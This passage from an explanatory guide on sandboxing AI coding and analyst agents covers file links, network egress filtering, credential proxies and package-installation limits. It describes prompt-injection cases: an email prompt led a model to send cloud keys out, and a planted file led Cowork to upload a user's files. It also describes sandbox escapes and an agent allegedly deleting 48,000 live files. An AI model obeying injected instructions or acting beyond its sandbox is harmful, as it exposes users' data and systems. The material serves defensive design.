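The third step is the hardest, because another process can replace a folder with a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. To avoid this, the program can open the file first without changing it, check where the opened file really is, and then work only with that open file. Linux can also check the path and open the file in one step with the `openat2` system call, which can refuse any path that leaves a given folder.

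Resolving paths doesn't catch hard links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and has no target to resolve. Linux doesn't allow hard links between separate mounts, which is another reason to give the sandbox its own mounts instead of relying on a rule about folder names.

Most links are harmless inside the retailer's sandbox because their targets aren't mounted there. A link to a home directory, for example, leads nowhere if the sandbox has no home directory. But the program that collects results from `/output` runs on the host, where the same link could lead to a real file, so it should reject links and accept only regular files.

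A person who approves a change can be misled by a link in the same way. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that six coding assistants could ask the user to approve a change to one file and then change another through a symbolic link. The vendors responded differently:

- Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw.
- Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report and then stopped replying. Wiz lists their fixes as in progress.
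- Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model.

According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, Anthropic's reason was that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the change. Claude Code has nevertheless resolved symbolic links since version 2.1.173. ITPro also says nobody has found evidence of real attacks.

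Anthropic has a point, because working in a stranger's project is risky whatever the prompt shows. But somebody who approves a change to `settings.json` hasn't approved a change to a different file, and trusting a folder doesn't obviously mean trusting files outside it. The prompt should show the resolved location, and the program should then write only to that location.

### The reported loss of 48,000 files

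Links can also cause damage without an attacker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 that a developer had accused Claude Code of deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that its author later deleted.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's article, describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent allegedly treated Windows junctions as real folders and followed them into the live files. The project's Git history also became unrecoverable, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

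Both articles depend on one person's account, so the loss and its cause remain allegations. The cause is plausible, because a deletion routine that follows links is a familiar bug. At the reported speed, about 468 files disappeared every second, so a person watching the screen couldn't have prevented most of the loss.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't support Windows directly, only Linux running inside Windows. If the developer was using Claude Code directly on Windows, that sandbox wasn't limiting which files it could delete. Even a working sandbox would have protected the live files only if they were outside the writable folder. It would be safer to give the test environment its own writable folder and mount the live files read-only. The deletion routine should also remove links without following them into the folders they point to.

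### Files that trusted programs execute later

The limits so far apply while the generated code runs, but some files cause no harm until another program reads them. Docker's *Workspace trust* lists several kinds that an agent in one of Docker's sandboxes can change:

- *Git hooks* are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit.
- *Editor tasks* are commands that a code editor runs for a project, in some cases as soon as the project opens.
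- *Build files* contain the commands that turn source code into a finished program.
- *CI configuration* tells a server which commands to run whenever somebody submits new code.

Suppose one of the retailer's programmers asks a coding agent to improve a build file inside a sandbox. The sandbox allows the change because the agent has permission to write to the project. Later, the programmer builds the project outside the sandbox, and the new commands run with all the programmer's rights. If one of them deletes the wrong folder, the sandbox can't limit the damage, even though it worked correctly. OpenAI gives a similar warning about scripts, build steps and shell startup files.

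*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could cause actions outside the sandbox, mostly because trusted programs on the host later acted on files the agents had written. Vendors have fixed five of the seven flaws, including all those in Cursor and Codex. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but rated them lower because it considered them hard to exploit.

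The three researchers' finding means that a buyer should ask which programs outside the sandbox read the agent's files, as well as which folders the agent can write to. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this kind of handover. Their claim that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place" goes too far, since such a sandbox still keeps generated code from directly deleting files elsewhere on the computer.

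### Settings read before the user trusts a folder

A project can also contain harmful settings before any agent works on it. This was true of the three Claude Code flaws described earlier, which Anthropic learned of between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, a stranger's project could define a hook in its settings, and Claude Code would run it during start-up. After the fix, Claude Code doesn't even parse these settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

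This repair covers what was in the folder when the user agreed. If the agreement applies to the whole folder, it also applies to any settings an agent changes later. A program can avoid this by tying the agreement to the file's contents and asking the user again after every change. The tool direnv, which loads settings when a programmer enters a folder, works this way.

### Protecting such files or distrusting them

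One fix is to stop the agent from writing to files that other programs execute. Codex keeps a project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only by default. If `.git` is instead a file that points to a history folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. The code editor Zed protects Git's own files even when the user has allowed the agent to write everywhere else.

This protection depends on a list of names, and every new development tool can add a file that belongs on it. It also hinders tasks that require changing such a file, as with the retailer's build file.

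The alternative is to let the agent write the file but treat it as untrusted when somebody reads it. Docker recommends reviewing files from a sandbox like a stranger's proposed change. In Docker's default setup, though, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately, so an open editor may act on a file before anyone reviews it. The agent can instead work on a separate copy of the project, and the programmer can copy the changes back after reading them. If that is too slow, the program that executes the file can run in a sandbox with the same limits as the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend this where possible and also advise recording which files an agent created.

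A programmer's project needs a mix of these fixes. Hooks and editor settings rarely need to change, so the sandbox can block changes to them, but changes to build files need review. The retailer's analyst agent is a simpler case because it produces only charts and tables, and nobody has to open its output folder as a project.

Even a table can contain instructions, because spreadsheet programs treat a value that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and a customer can begin a delivery note with an equals sign. The program that collects the files should therefore create spreadsheets in a format that marks each such value as text, instead of passing on the CSV file that the generated code wrote.

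## Blocking and filtering network access

The analyst agent's file policy keeps home directories out of the sandbox, but the generated Python still has to read the customer data in `/data`. With an open network connection, it could send that data to any computer on the internet. There are three levels of egress:

- *No network*: the code can't exchange messages with any other computer.
- *Filtered access*: all traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards messages to permitted destinations and refuses the rest.
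- *Open access*: the code can contact any address on the internet.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, has a preset for each level, according to the programming site DZone. The middle preset permits a list of destinations that programmers commonly need. An earlier version of Docker's settings blocked private addresses, which companies use for their internal servers, even when the rest of the internet was open.

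| What the code tries to do | No network | Filtered access | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download region outlines from a permitted map server | fails | works | works |
| Send customer data to an unknown server | fails | fails | works |
| Upload customer data to a stranger's account at a permitted service | fails | works, unless the proxy also checks the account | works |
| Connect to the retailer's payroll server | fails | fails, unless the server is on the list | works, unless a rule blocks private addresses |

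These levels apply only to code in the sandbox. The agent's own program runs outside it, where it contacts the model's provider, queries the database and handles calls to `send_report`. An agent whose sandbox has no network access can therefore still email the wrong file.

### One request through a proxy

Suppose the analyst wants a map of repeat customers instead of a bar chart. The generated Python needs region outlines from `https://maps.example/regions/2026.json`, and the sandbox filters network access.

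1. *Name lookup.* A computer needs a numeric address before it can connect to `maps.example`. Without a proxy, the code would ask a DNS server, which translates names into addresses. Here it leaves the lookup to the proxy.
2. *Proxy.* The code connects to the proxy and asks, in readable text, for a connection to `maps.example`.
3. *Destination check.* The proxy looks for the name on its allowlist and refuses the request if the name isn't there. It then looks up the address. It should also refuse private addresses, because the owner of a name can point it at any address, including the payroll server's.
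4. *Encrypted connection.* The code and the map server agree on keys using TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The code's opening message normally repeats the server's name in readable form. After that, the proxy forwards data it can't read.
5. *Reply.* The map server returns the encrypted file, and the proxy passes it on.

A decrypting proxy splits the fourth step into two encrypted connections, one with the code and one with the map server. The proxy sends the code a certificate it issued itself for `maps.example`, so an administrator must first configure the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificates.

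| Step | What a proxy can read without decrypting | What it can read with decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup, if the proxy handles it | the name | the name |
| Proxy and destination check | name, port and numeric address | the same |
| Encrypted connection | usually the server's name, plus the size and timing of messages | the full web address, login details and all data sent |
| Reply | size and timing | the contents |

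### Gaps in the filter

A network filter that doesn't cover DNS lookups can let data leave a sandbox, because a lookup can carry data to a DNS server run by the domain's owner. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes this flaw in Docker Sandboxes, whose allowlist covered web requests but not lookups. Docker fixed it in version 0.33.0, according to VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints* (2026).

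A sandbox also needs to block every route around the proxy. Many programs find the proxy through an environment variable, which generated code can ignore. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to the proxy. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that its proxy handles all outgoing TCP connections, which web traffic normally uses, even from programs that aren't set up for a proxy. Docker disables UDP, which ordinary name lookups use, by default. It applies the network policy to lookups made through its own DNS server.

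A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the code supplies, which it can't verify. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach a blocked host through a connection to an allowed one. It recommends a decrypting proxy where that risk matters.

Encrypted Client Hello, a newer addition to TLS, hides the server's name in the opening message. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added it in April 2026. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an observer can then tell which company hosts the site a user is visiting, but not which site it is. The proxy still gets a name in the second step but can no longer compare it with the name in the fourth.

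A decrypting proxy handles every password and customer record in readable form, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. Some programs also reject the proxy's certificate. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud can fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox. For users with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic suggests the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting, which loosens the sandbox.

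### Why file and network limits need each other

Code can steal a secret over the network only if it can read the file containing the secret and send data out. If it can read a cloud key and has unrestricted outbound access, it can copy the key to an attacker's server in one request. Blocking either file access or outbound access prevents this.

Network rules are usually stored in a file, so a sandbox also needs to limit which files the code can change. Code that can edit the list of permitted domains can add a domain to it, so Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files. Code that can edit the user's shell startup file can, as with a Git hook, leave a command that later runs outside the sandbox.

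Anthropic advises users to check that a new exception to a file rule doesn't undo a network rule, or the reverse. The riskiest exceptions are in `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that run outside the sandbox, where neither kind of rule applies. Administrators can stop developers from adding permitted domains, but can't stop them from adding commands to `excludedCommands`. When organisation-wide rules are active in Docker Sandboxes, Docker ignores developers' own allow rules.

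### The theft that succeeded in 24 of 25 runs

Neither kind of limit blocked the attack in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise of February 2026. The malicious prompt came in an email that looked like ordinary teamwork. It listed several routine-looking set-up steps, one of which was to send the employee's Amazon cloud keys to an outside server.

Because the user had submitted the prompt, Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment could have stopped the attack, and says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same as the model. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general, but it's a good reason not to rely on the model to stop them.

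The network limit also must not depend on the user's judgment. When a sandboxed command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission, and a user who thinks the task is routine may well agree. If an administrator sets `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, the proxy blocks the request without prompting the user.

Anthropic's staff later shared the prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, and then realised that this put other agents at risk, because some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. An egress limit would protect those agents too, even though nobody had aimed the prompt at them.

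Detecting a stolen key afterwards may be too late to prevent its use. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried the Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds, and had tried all of them within 15 minutes. A company that checks its logs once a day could not have reacted in time, although a thief who steals one key privately may act more slowly than these bots did with images that anyone could download.

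### An allowlist grants functions

An allowlist would have stopped that theft only if the outside server wasn't on it. In a separate case, files could leave Claude Cowork through an address that Anthropic had to permit.

Cowork needs access to `api.anthropic.com` to call the model, but the same address accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a malicious file could lead the model to upload a user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy forwarded the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now says it is better understood as a "capability grant".

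The argument has four steps:

1. A proxy that checks only the destination treats every request to that destination alike.
2. Most online services have many functions, and some of them store whatever the sender supplies.
3. Many services let anyone open an account and read what arrives there.
4. Permitting such a service for one purpose therefore also permits sending data to a stranger.

The third step doesn't apply to every destination. If only the retailer's employees can log in to a server, a stranger can't collect data there. A site that only publishes files is also less risky, although its operator can still read the web addresses that visitors request. For each entry on the list, the retailer should ask who can read what the code sends there. For `github.com`, which Anthropic cites as an example of an overly broad domain, that can be anyone with an account. Even so, an allowlist that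 includes `github.com` is safer than open access, because it still blocks unlisted servers.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry its virtual machine's session token, so it rejects an upload that uses someone else's key, even though the upload is addressed to Anthropic's API. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

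This fix controls which account receives the files, but the code can still use any function the session's token permits. Anderson's first requirement for an enforcement point was that nobody can tamper with it. Because the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the generated code, it meets that requirement only if the code can't gain the rights to change it.

Other proxies also check the function. Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, sends all Git traffic through a separate proxy. Anthropic says this proxy checks, for example, that the agent submits code only to the configured branch. The proxy then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The retailer could write a similar rule for its map server that permits downloads from `/regions/` and refuses uploads.

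A rule that limits sandboxed code to approved servers can still fail if one of those servers passes data elsewhere. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. Vercel had no fix when the article appeared on 13 October, and AIR, the security company that found the flaw, knew of no attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal security tests reached the internet in July through a package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use. A server that sandboxed code can reach should therefore have its own allowlist for outbound connections.

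### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Code often needs a key to log in to the services it may use, and it can copy a key stored in a file or an environment variable. Keeping the key only in memory may not protect it. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported that code with administrator rights in its sandboxes could read a user's API credential from another process's memory. Code had those rights by default. Daytona patched the flaw on the day it received the report.

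A proxy can add the key after the request has left the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works:

1. The user stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`.
3. The code sends a request with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. The proxy checks whether this destination may receive the key, and replaces the placeholder with it.
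5. The proxy forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

LangChain and Blaxel, which also offer sandboxes for agents, have similar proxies. Blaxel's documentation says its proxy intercepts encrypted traffic to add the login details. Any such proxy has to do this, because the login details are inside the encrypted part of the request. If the code uses an unencrypted connection, Docker's proxy forwards the request without adding the key.

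A thief who copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. The method may also help with the problem Anthropic had, because a proxy that overwrites login details removes a stranger's key as well as the placeholder.

However, code can misuse a key it can't read. If the PocketOS agent had worked behind such a proxy holding the same Railway token, the proxy would have added the token to the request that deleted the volume. Docker Sandboxes has the same limitation with SSH, a common way to log in to servers. The private keys stay on the host, but Docker says any process in the sandbox can request a login or signature that uses them, unless the user turns this feature off.

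Keys therefore need narrow permissions even when they stay outside the sandbox. Narrow permissions also help if a key leaks. In the second round of the decoy experiment, bots didn't spend any money with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions, according to Help Net Security.

A service can also send a key back in its reply, for example by repeating the request in an error message. For some types of secret, Docker's proxy searches replies for the key, including in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker warns that this can't catch everything, because a service might split the key across two fields.

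### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

The fourth step, the destination check, failed in Docker Sandboxes between September and November 2026. The product lets users install *kits*, which are packaged configurations for agents. A kit specifies which keys it needs and which domains should receive them. When a third-party kit needs a key, the user approves those domains and Docker saves the approval.

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the proxy checked only that the user had approved a key for that service, and took the domains from the kit's current version instead of the saved ones. A malicious update to an approved kit could therefore redirect the key to a new server without new approval from the user.

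Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a dummy key. Thirteen built-in integrations used the same code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, though he tested only Anthropic's. When the article appeared on 1 December, nobody had reported a real attack. An attack would have been hard to notice, because the log recorded that the connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

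On the newest version of the standard scale, Kennedy rates the severity 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6. They disagree on whether the score should include harm to the account behind the stolen key. That harm is most of the damage to a user, so Kennedy's score is probably the better guide.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. PCQuest reports that the proxy now enforces the approved domains. It also advises users to replace any key that may have leaked, because updating doesn't undo a leak. According to Docker's documentation, a kit that requests more domains now needs a new approval.

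The general mistake was recording a decision but not checking the record when it was needed. Other proxies can avoid this by comparing the destination with the user's approval every time they add a key, and by logging which key they sent to which destination. Users can limit the damage by storing a key for only one sandbox, since Docker otherwise makes it available to every sandbox on the computer.

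An unattended job has nobody present to give approval. If an approval is missing, Docker starts the sandbox without the key. The job may then fail, but the key stays on the host.

### Working without a network

Having no network avoids the problems with filters, permitted services and redirected keys, at least for the code in the sandbox. Calculations and charts based on local files still work, but several ordinary tasks fail:

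- installing a package or an update
- fetching code from a Git server, or submitting it
- calling a web service, for example to get today's exchange rates
- using a library that downloads fonts, maps or sample data the first time it runs
- running tests that contact a real service

The sandbox should refuse connections immediately, so that the code doesn't wait for a reply until it reaches its time limit. The program that manages the sandbox should also tell the model why the connection failed, for example with the message "This sandbox has no network. Region outlines are in `/data/maps`." Otherwise the model may waste several attempts on other download methods.

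That message works only if somebody has already fetched the outlines. In prefetching, a program outside the sandbox downloads the files before the code runs and puts them in a read-only folder. This suits slow-changing data that many tasks need, such as maps, public holidays and last quarter's exchange rates. It doesn't help with a question that needs data nobody thought to download.

For those questions, the retailer can run a separate process that has filtered network access but no customer data. The analysis code requests a file from this process, which downloads it and places it in the sandbox. But if the code can choose the full web address, it can put customer data in the address, and the process will send that data out. A narrow request such as `get_outlines(year)` can leak much less data. With ten permitted years, each call can reveal at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is less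 than one letter of a customer's name typically takes to store. A limit of five calls per task keeps the total below 17 bits.

Alternatively, the model can choose the downloads before anyone puts customer data in the sandbox. The address then can't contain that data, so the model can choose more freely, though it may not yet know everything it needs. With either method, the second process should check the type and size of each file. The agent should treat the contents as untrusted, because a downloaded file can contain instructions, just as a delivery note can.

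The analyst agent can work this way because its program runs the database queries outside the sandbox and copies the results in. A coding agent usually needs more access, but not always for the whole job. Docker's kits can list one set of permitted domains for installation and another for when the agent is running, so a server needed only during set-up doesn't have to stay reachable afterwards.

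## Limiting which packages generated code can install

A sandbox without a network can't download packages, so whatever the generated code needs must be there beforehand or arrive through an exception. Suppose the analyst agent wants to draw a chart and the model writes `pip install matplotlib`. That short command is a model output with effects of its own:

- It downloads other people's code from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.
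- It may execute some of that code during installation, before the agent's own script has started.
- It also installs all of matplotlib's dependencies.

Installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to earlier research cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

An install command can go wrong in four ways:

- *Nonexistent package*: the model invented the name, which is package hallucination.
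- *Malicious package*: somebody wrote or altered the package to do harm.
- *Vulnerable version*: the package is honest but has a known security flaw that a later release fixes.
- *Unnecessary package*: the task didn't need it, and it adds code that can fail and people who can make mistakes.

If a model generates the name of a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and does no harm. But anyone can register an unused name for free, and every user whose model later generates that name then installs that person's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

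### Invented names in 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models Python and JavaScript programming questions and collected 576,000 code samples. Only about 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

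The models' output contained 2.23 million package references, and 19.7% of them were to packages that don't exist. These false references used 205,474 different names. The error rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models.

Slopsquatting works only if models repeat the package names they invent. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the repeated names by running the same prompts.

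Those models are now obsolete. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. That is close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024, but this time the only open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. 104 of the invented names came from all five models.

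Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. People had registered 25 of the 2,282 within about six months, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. The other owners may include researchers who reserved a name to protect it. At least 23 other names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed, and the models still suggested them. Any single invented name currently carries a small but real risk.

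### Agents that can search a registry

Churilov's models answered from memory. An agent can look up package names, which reduces invented names but doesn't eliminate them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that giving them retrieved package information cut the share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names during decoding to keep the model from completing an invented one. As with constrained tool arguments, the model can still choose the wrong name from the real ones.

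An agent that checks only whether a package exists can also accept a bad one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for the suspicious package names that local coding models suggest. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects, so they would pass this check.

Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in four coding products. They gave the agents whole projects and altered the documentation to lead them to a bad package. The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but most agents missed instructions to install from an untrusted server, which look like ordinary company settings. In 270 runs where the project's dependency list included a vulnerable version, no agent refused to install it. Opus 4.8 often named the flaw, but only after installing the package.

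The models had information about the flaws but didn't apply it. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused one vulnerable package in all ten runs, up from two runs without that instruction. Prompts that mentioned only package names and sources didn't change how the models handled versions. Anyone who relies on a prompt therefore has to anticipate every failure.

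Newer agents also tend to choose old versions when they rely on memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 tasks to Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among runs that used the expected package, Claude Code declared a version older than the latest release in 29% and OpenCode in 39%. None of these cases involved npm or PyPI, where the agents mostly used install commands that select the latest release automatically. In all 60 runs for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, the agents declared outdated versions because they typed them from memory.

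An old version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose a few deliberately, for example to work with an older compiler. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often these agents introduce security flaws, but they do show that access to a registry helps only when the agent uses it.

In the same experiment, Opus never declared the popular package that the task was built around in 21 of 30 npm runs without the checker. A model can evidently manage without a package more often than its popularity suggests, though the study didn't compare the quality of the resulting code.

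### One charting package brings ten others

Suppose the retailer keeps a list of packages that may appear in an install command, and `matplotlib` is on it. The checker reads `pip install matplotlib`, finds the name on the list and approves the command.

Version 3.10 of matplotlib needs nine other packages, including numpy and pillow. One of the nine, python-dateutil, needs a package called six. When the agent asks for matplotlib, pip therefore installs eleven packages. The checker tested only matplotlib's name, because pip reads the other ten names from the packages' metadata after the check.

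Matplotlib also accepts a wide range of versions for these packages, and pip normally picks the newest. If an attacker takes over the account of someone who maintains one of the ten, the next installation of matplotlib can include the attacker's release, with no change to the command or the retailer's list.

To fix this, the program should work out the complete set of packages before installing anything and check all eleven names and versions. It should use only prebuilt packages for this step, because pip may have to run a source package's code just to determine its dependencies.

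### Six limits

- A *prebuilt environment* contains every package the code may use, and the code can't install more.
- An *internal mirror* is a company server with copies of approved packages. The sandbox's network rules make it the only source the installer can reach.
- An *allowlist of packages and versions* covers everything that the installer may accept, including indirect dependencies.
- A *lockfile with hashes* records the exact version of every package and a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The installer computes the hash of each download and refuses a file that doesn't match.
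- A *minimum age* makes the installer ignore releases that are newer than a set number of hours or days.
- *Disabled install scripts* keep packages from running their own commands during installation.

The table shows what each limit does on its own. It covers invented package names only where a stranger has since registered them, because otherwise the installation fails anyway.

| Limit | Invented name | Malicious package | Vulnerable version | Unnecessary package |
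|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt environment | stops | stops, unless the image contains it | allows if the image is out of date | stops, unless the image contains it |
| Internal mirror with approved copies | stops | stops, unless somebody approved it | stops if somebody removes old copies | allows if the mirror has it |
| Allowlist of direct names only | stops | allows as an indirect dependency | allows | stops if unlisted |
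| Allowlist of all packages and versions | stops | stops, unless listed | stops, unless listed | stops if unlisted |
| Lockfile with hashes | stops, unless locked | stops releases made after locking | allows if locked | allows if locked |
| Minimum age | stops only while the package is new | stops if somebody finds it in time | allows, and can delay the fix | allows |
| Disabled install scripts | allows | stops only code that runs during installation | allows | allows |

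Some of these limits are easy to set up wrongly. Many mirrors save time but will fetch any package from the public registry on request, whether or not anyone has approved it. A lockfile limits an agent only if the agent can't rewrite it and the installer refuses anything outside it. A matching hash shows that the file is the same one somebody locked, so if that file was malicious, the installer will still install it.

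A mirror with approved copies of packages is the best defense against the untrusted servers that Bagmar and Saraf's agents accepted. Even if the project's documentation lists an untrusted server, the sandbox can't connect to it.

npm, which GitHub owns, used to run packages' install scripts automatically. npm 12 turns these scripts off by default, and a project must approve each package whose scripts it wants to run, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Some packages need install scripts to compile code. In earlier versions, packages that came directly from a Git repository could execute code during installation even with scripts off. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes a separate setting that blocks those packages, and npm 12 blocks them by default. Python's pip has a similar option, `--only-binary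 :all:`, which accepts only prebuilt packages and unpacks them without running a build script.

A package that does nothing during installation can still run code when a program imports it. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 imitation packages that did this in February 2026. They began stealing data at import, then normally waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more thoroughly. A short trial run could have missed that second stage. Disabling install scripts therefore supplements the sandbox's file and network limits, which still apply at import.

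### Checking packages before the agent writes them down

A checker can also work earlier than the installer. YUL, the program that Sharma and colleagues built, is a hook that runs whenever a coding agent tries to change a project's list of dependencies or install a particular version:

1. It reads each package name and version in the proposed change.
2. It asks the registry for the latest release.
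3. If the package doesn't exist or the version excludes the latest release, it blocks the change and tells the model what to correct.
4. It checks the model's next attempt in the same way.

With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes mistook the correction for a prompt injection because the correction mentioned releases newer than the model's training data, but Opus did not. Claude Code labeled the message as coming from a hook, while OpenCode returned it as an unexplained tool error. A program that refuses a package should therefore identify the component that refused it.

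YUL also missed two old versions in a part of the file that it doesn't parse. A mirror doesn't have this weakness, because the installer has to request every package from it, however the project declares the package.

### The npm compromise of 19 May 2026

All of these limits have more difficulty stopping a malicious new release of a well-known package. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 versions of 323 npm packages within one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. In this campaign, attackers steal login details and use them to publish malicious updates to legitimate packages. This time the targets included AntV, a family of charting libraries.

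Suppose the retailer's web programmers had asked a coding agent that day to add an AntV chart to the sales dashboard.

- A check that the package exists would have passed, and so would an allowlist of names, because the agent had chosen the right package.
- A lockfile from early May would have protected the packages already in it. For the new charting package, the installer would have recorded the malicious version and its matching hash.
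- A minimum age of one day would have selected a release from before the attack. After that day, the result would have depended on whether npm had removed the bad versions.
- Disabled install scripts would have helped only against code that needed them.
- A mirror with approved copies would have been safe unless somebody had approved an update that day.

YUL requires the latest release, so for an affected package it would have rejected a safe older version and recommended the malicious one. This follows from its rule, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test such a case. A safer rule would require the newest release that is old enough and has no known vulnerability.

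The attackers also attached fake-looking provenance signatures, which are supposed to show where a package was built, so the presence of a signature proves little. They tried to make lasting changes to the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code, and removing the package alone may not undo those changes. TechRadar advised going back to releases from before 18 May and replacing any exposed credentials.

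Four weeks after npm 12 came out on 8 July, another worm, ChainDrop, spread through npm. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than 1,300. The attackers had taken over GitHub accounts linked to popular libraries. Antipov (2026), in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, points out that the infected packages could reach applications through indirect dependencies that the developers didn't know about. Npm 12's safer default evidently didn't end such attacks, and it can't help anyone who still uses an older version.

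### How long to wait for a new release

A minimum release age takes the least effort of the limits that would have worked on 19 May, and installers have begun to adopt it. Robert, a blogger who checked the dates in npm's registry, reports that pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026. Npm has had a similar setting, `min-release-age`, since February, but it is off by default.

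Waiting to install a new release works because other people install it first, and some of them examine it. A seven-day wait blocks every malicious release that the registry removes within seven days, but not malware that goes unnoticed for longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that began in August 2023 and had published eight malicious packages by October 2026.

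Release delays also hold back security fixes. Sharma and colleagues object that a project then runs for longer with a flaw that the package's maintainers have already fixed. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, so those extra days can be the most dangerous.

The objection is serious for the retailer's public website, which anyone can attack as soon as a flaw becomes known. It matters much less for the analyst agent, whose code runs in a sandbox without a network and reads only the results of its own queries, so a week's wait is reasonable there. The website could use a one-day wait, with an exception when an independent vulnerability database confirms that a release fixes a serious flaw. Release notes aren't enough confirmation, because an attacker who publishes a malicious version also writes its notes.

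Npm 12 supports such exceptions and warns the user when the age rule blocks a security fix, according to npm's release notes. In an unattended job, the program that runs the installer has to pass that warning on to a person.

### Installing first, running afterwards

Most generated code needs its packages throughout the task but needs the network only to install them. In a two-phase arrangement, a setup phase installs packages with network access, and the generated code then runs without it. OpenAI's Codex works this way in the cloud. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the sequence:

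1. Codex creates a container and copies the chosen branch of the project into it.
2. A setup script installs the packages, with internet access and any secrets the user has provided for it.
3. Codex removes those secrets and applies the network settings for the agent, which block the internet by default.
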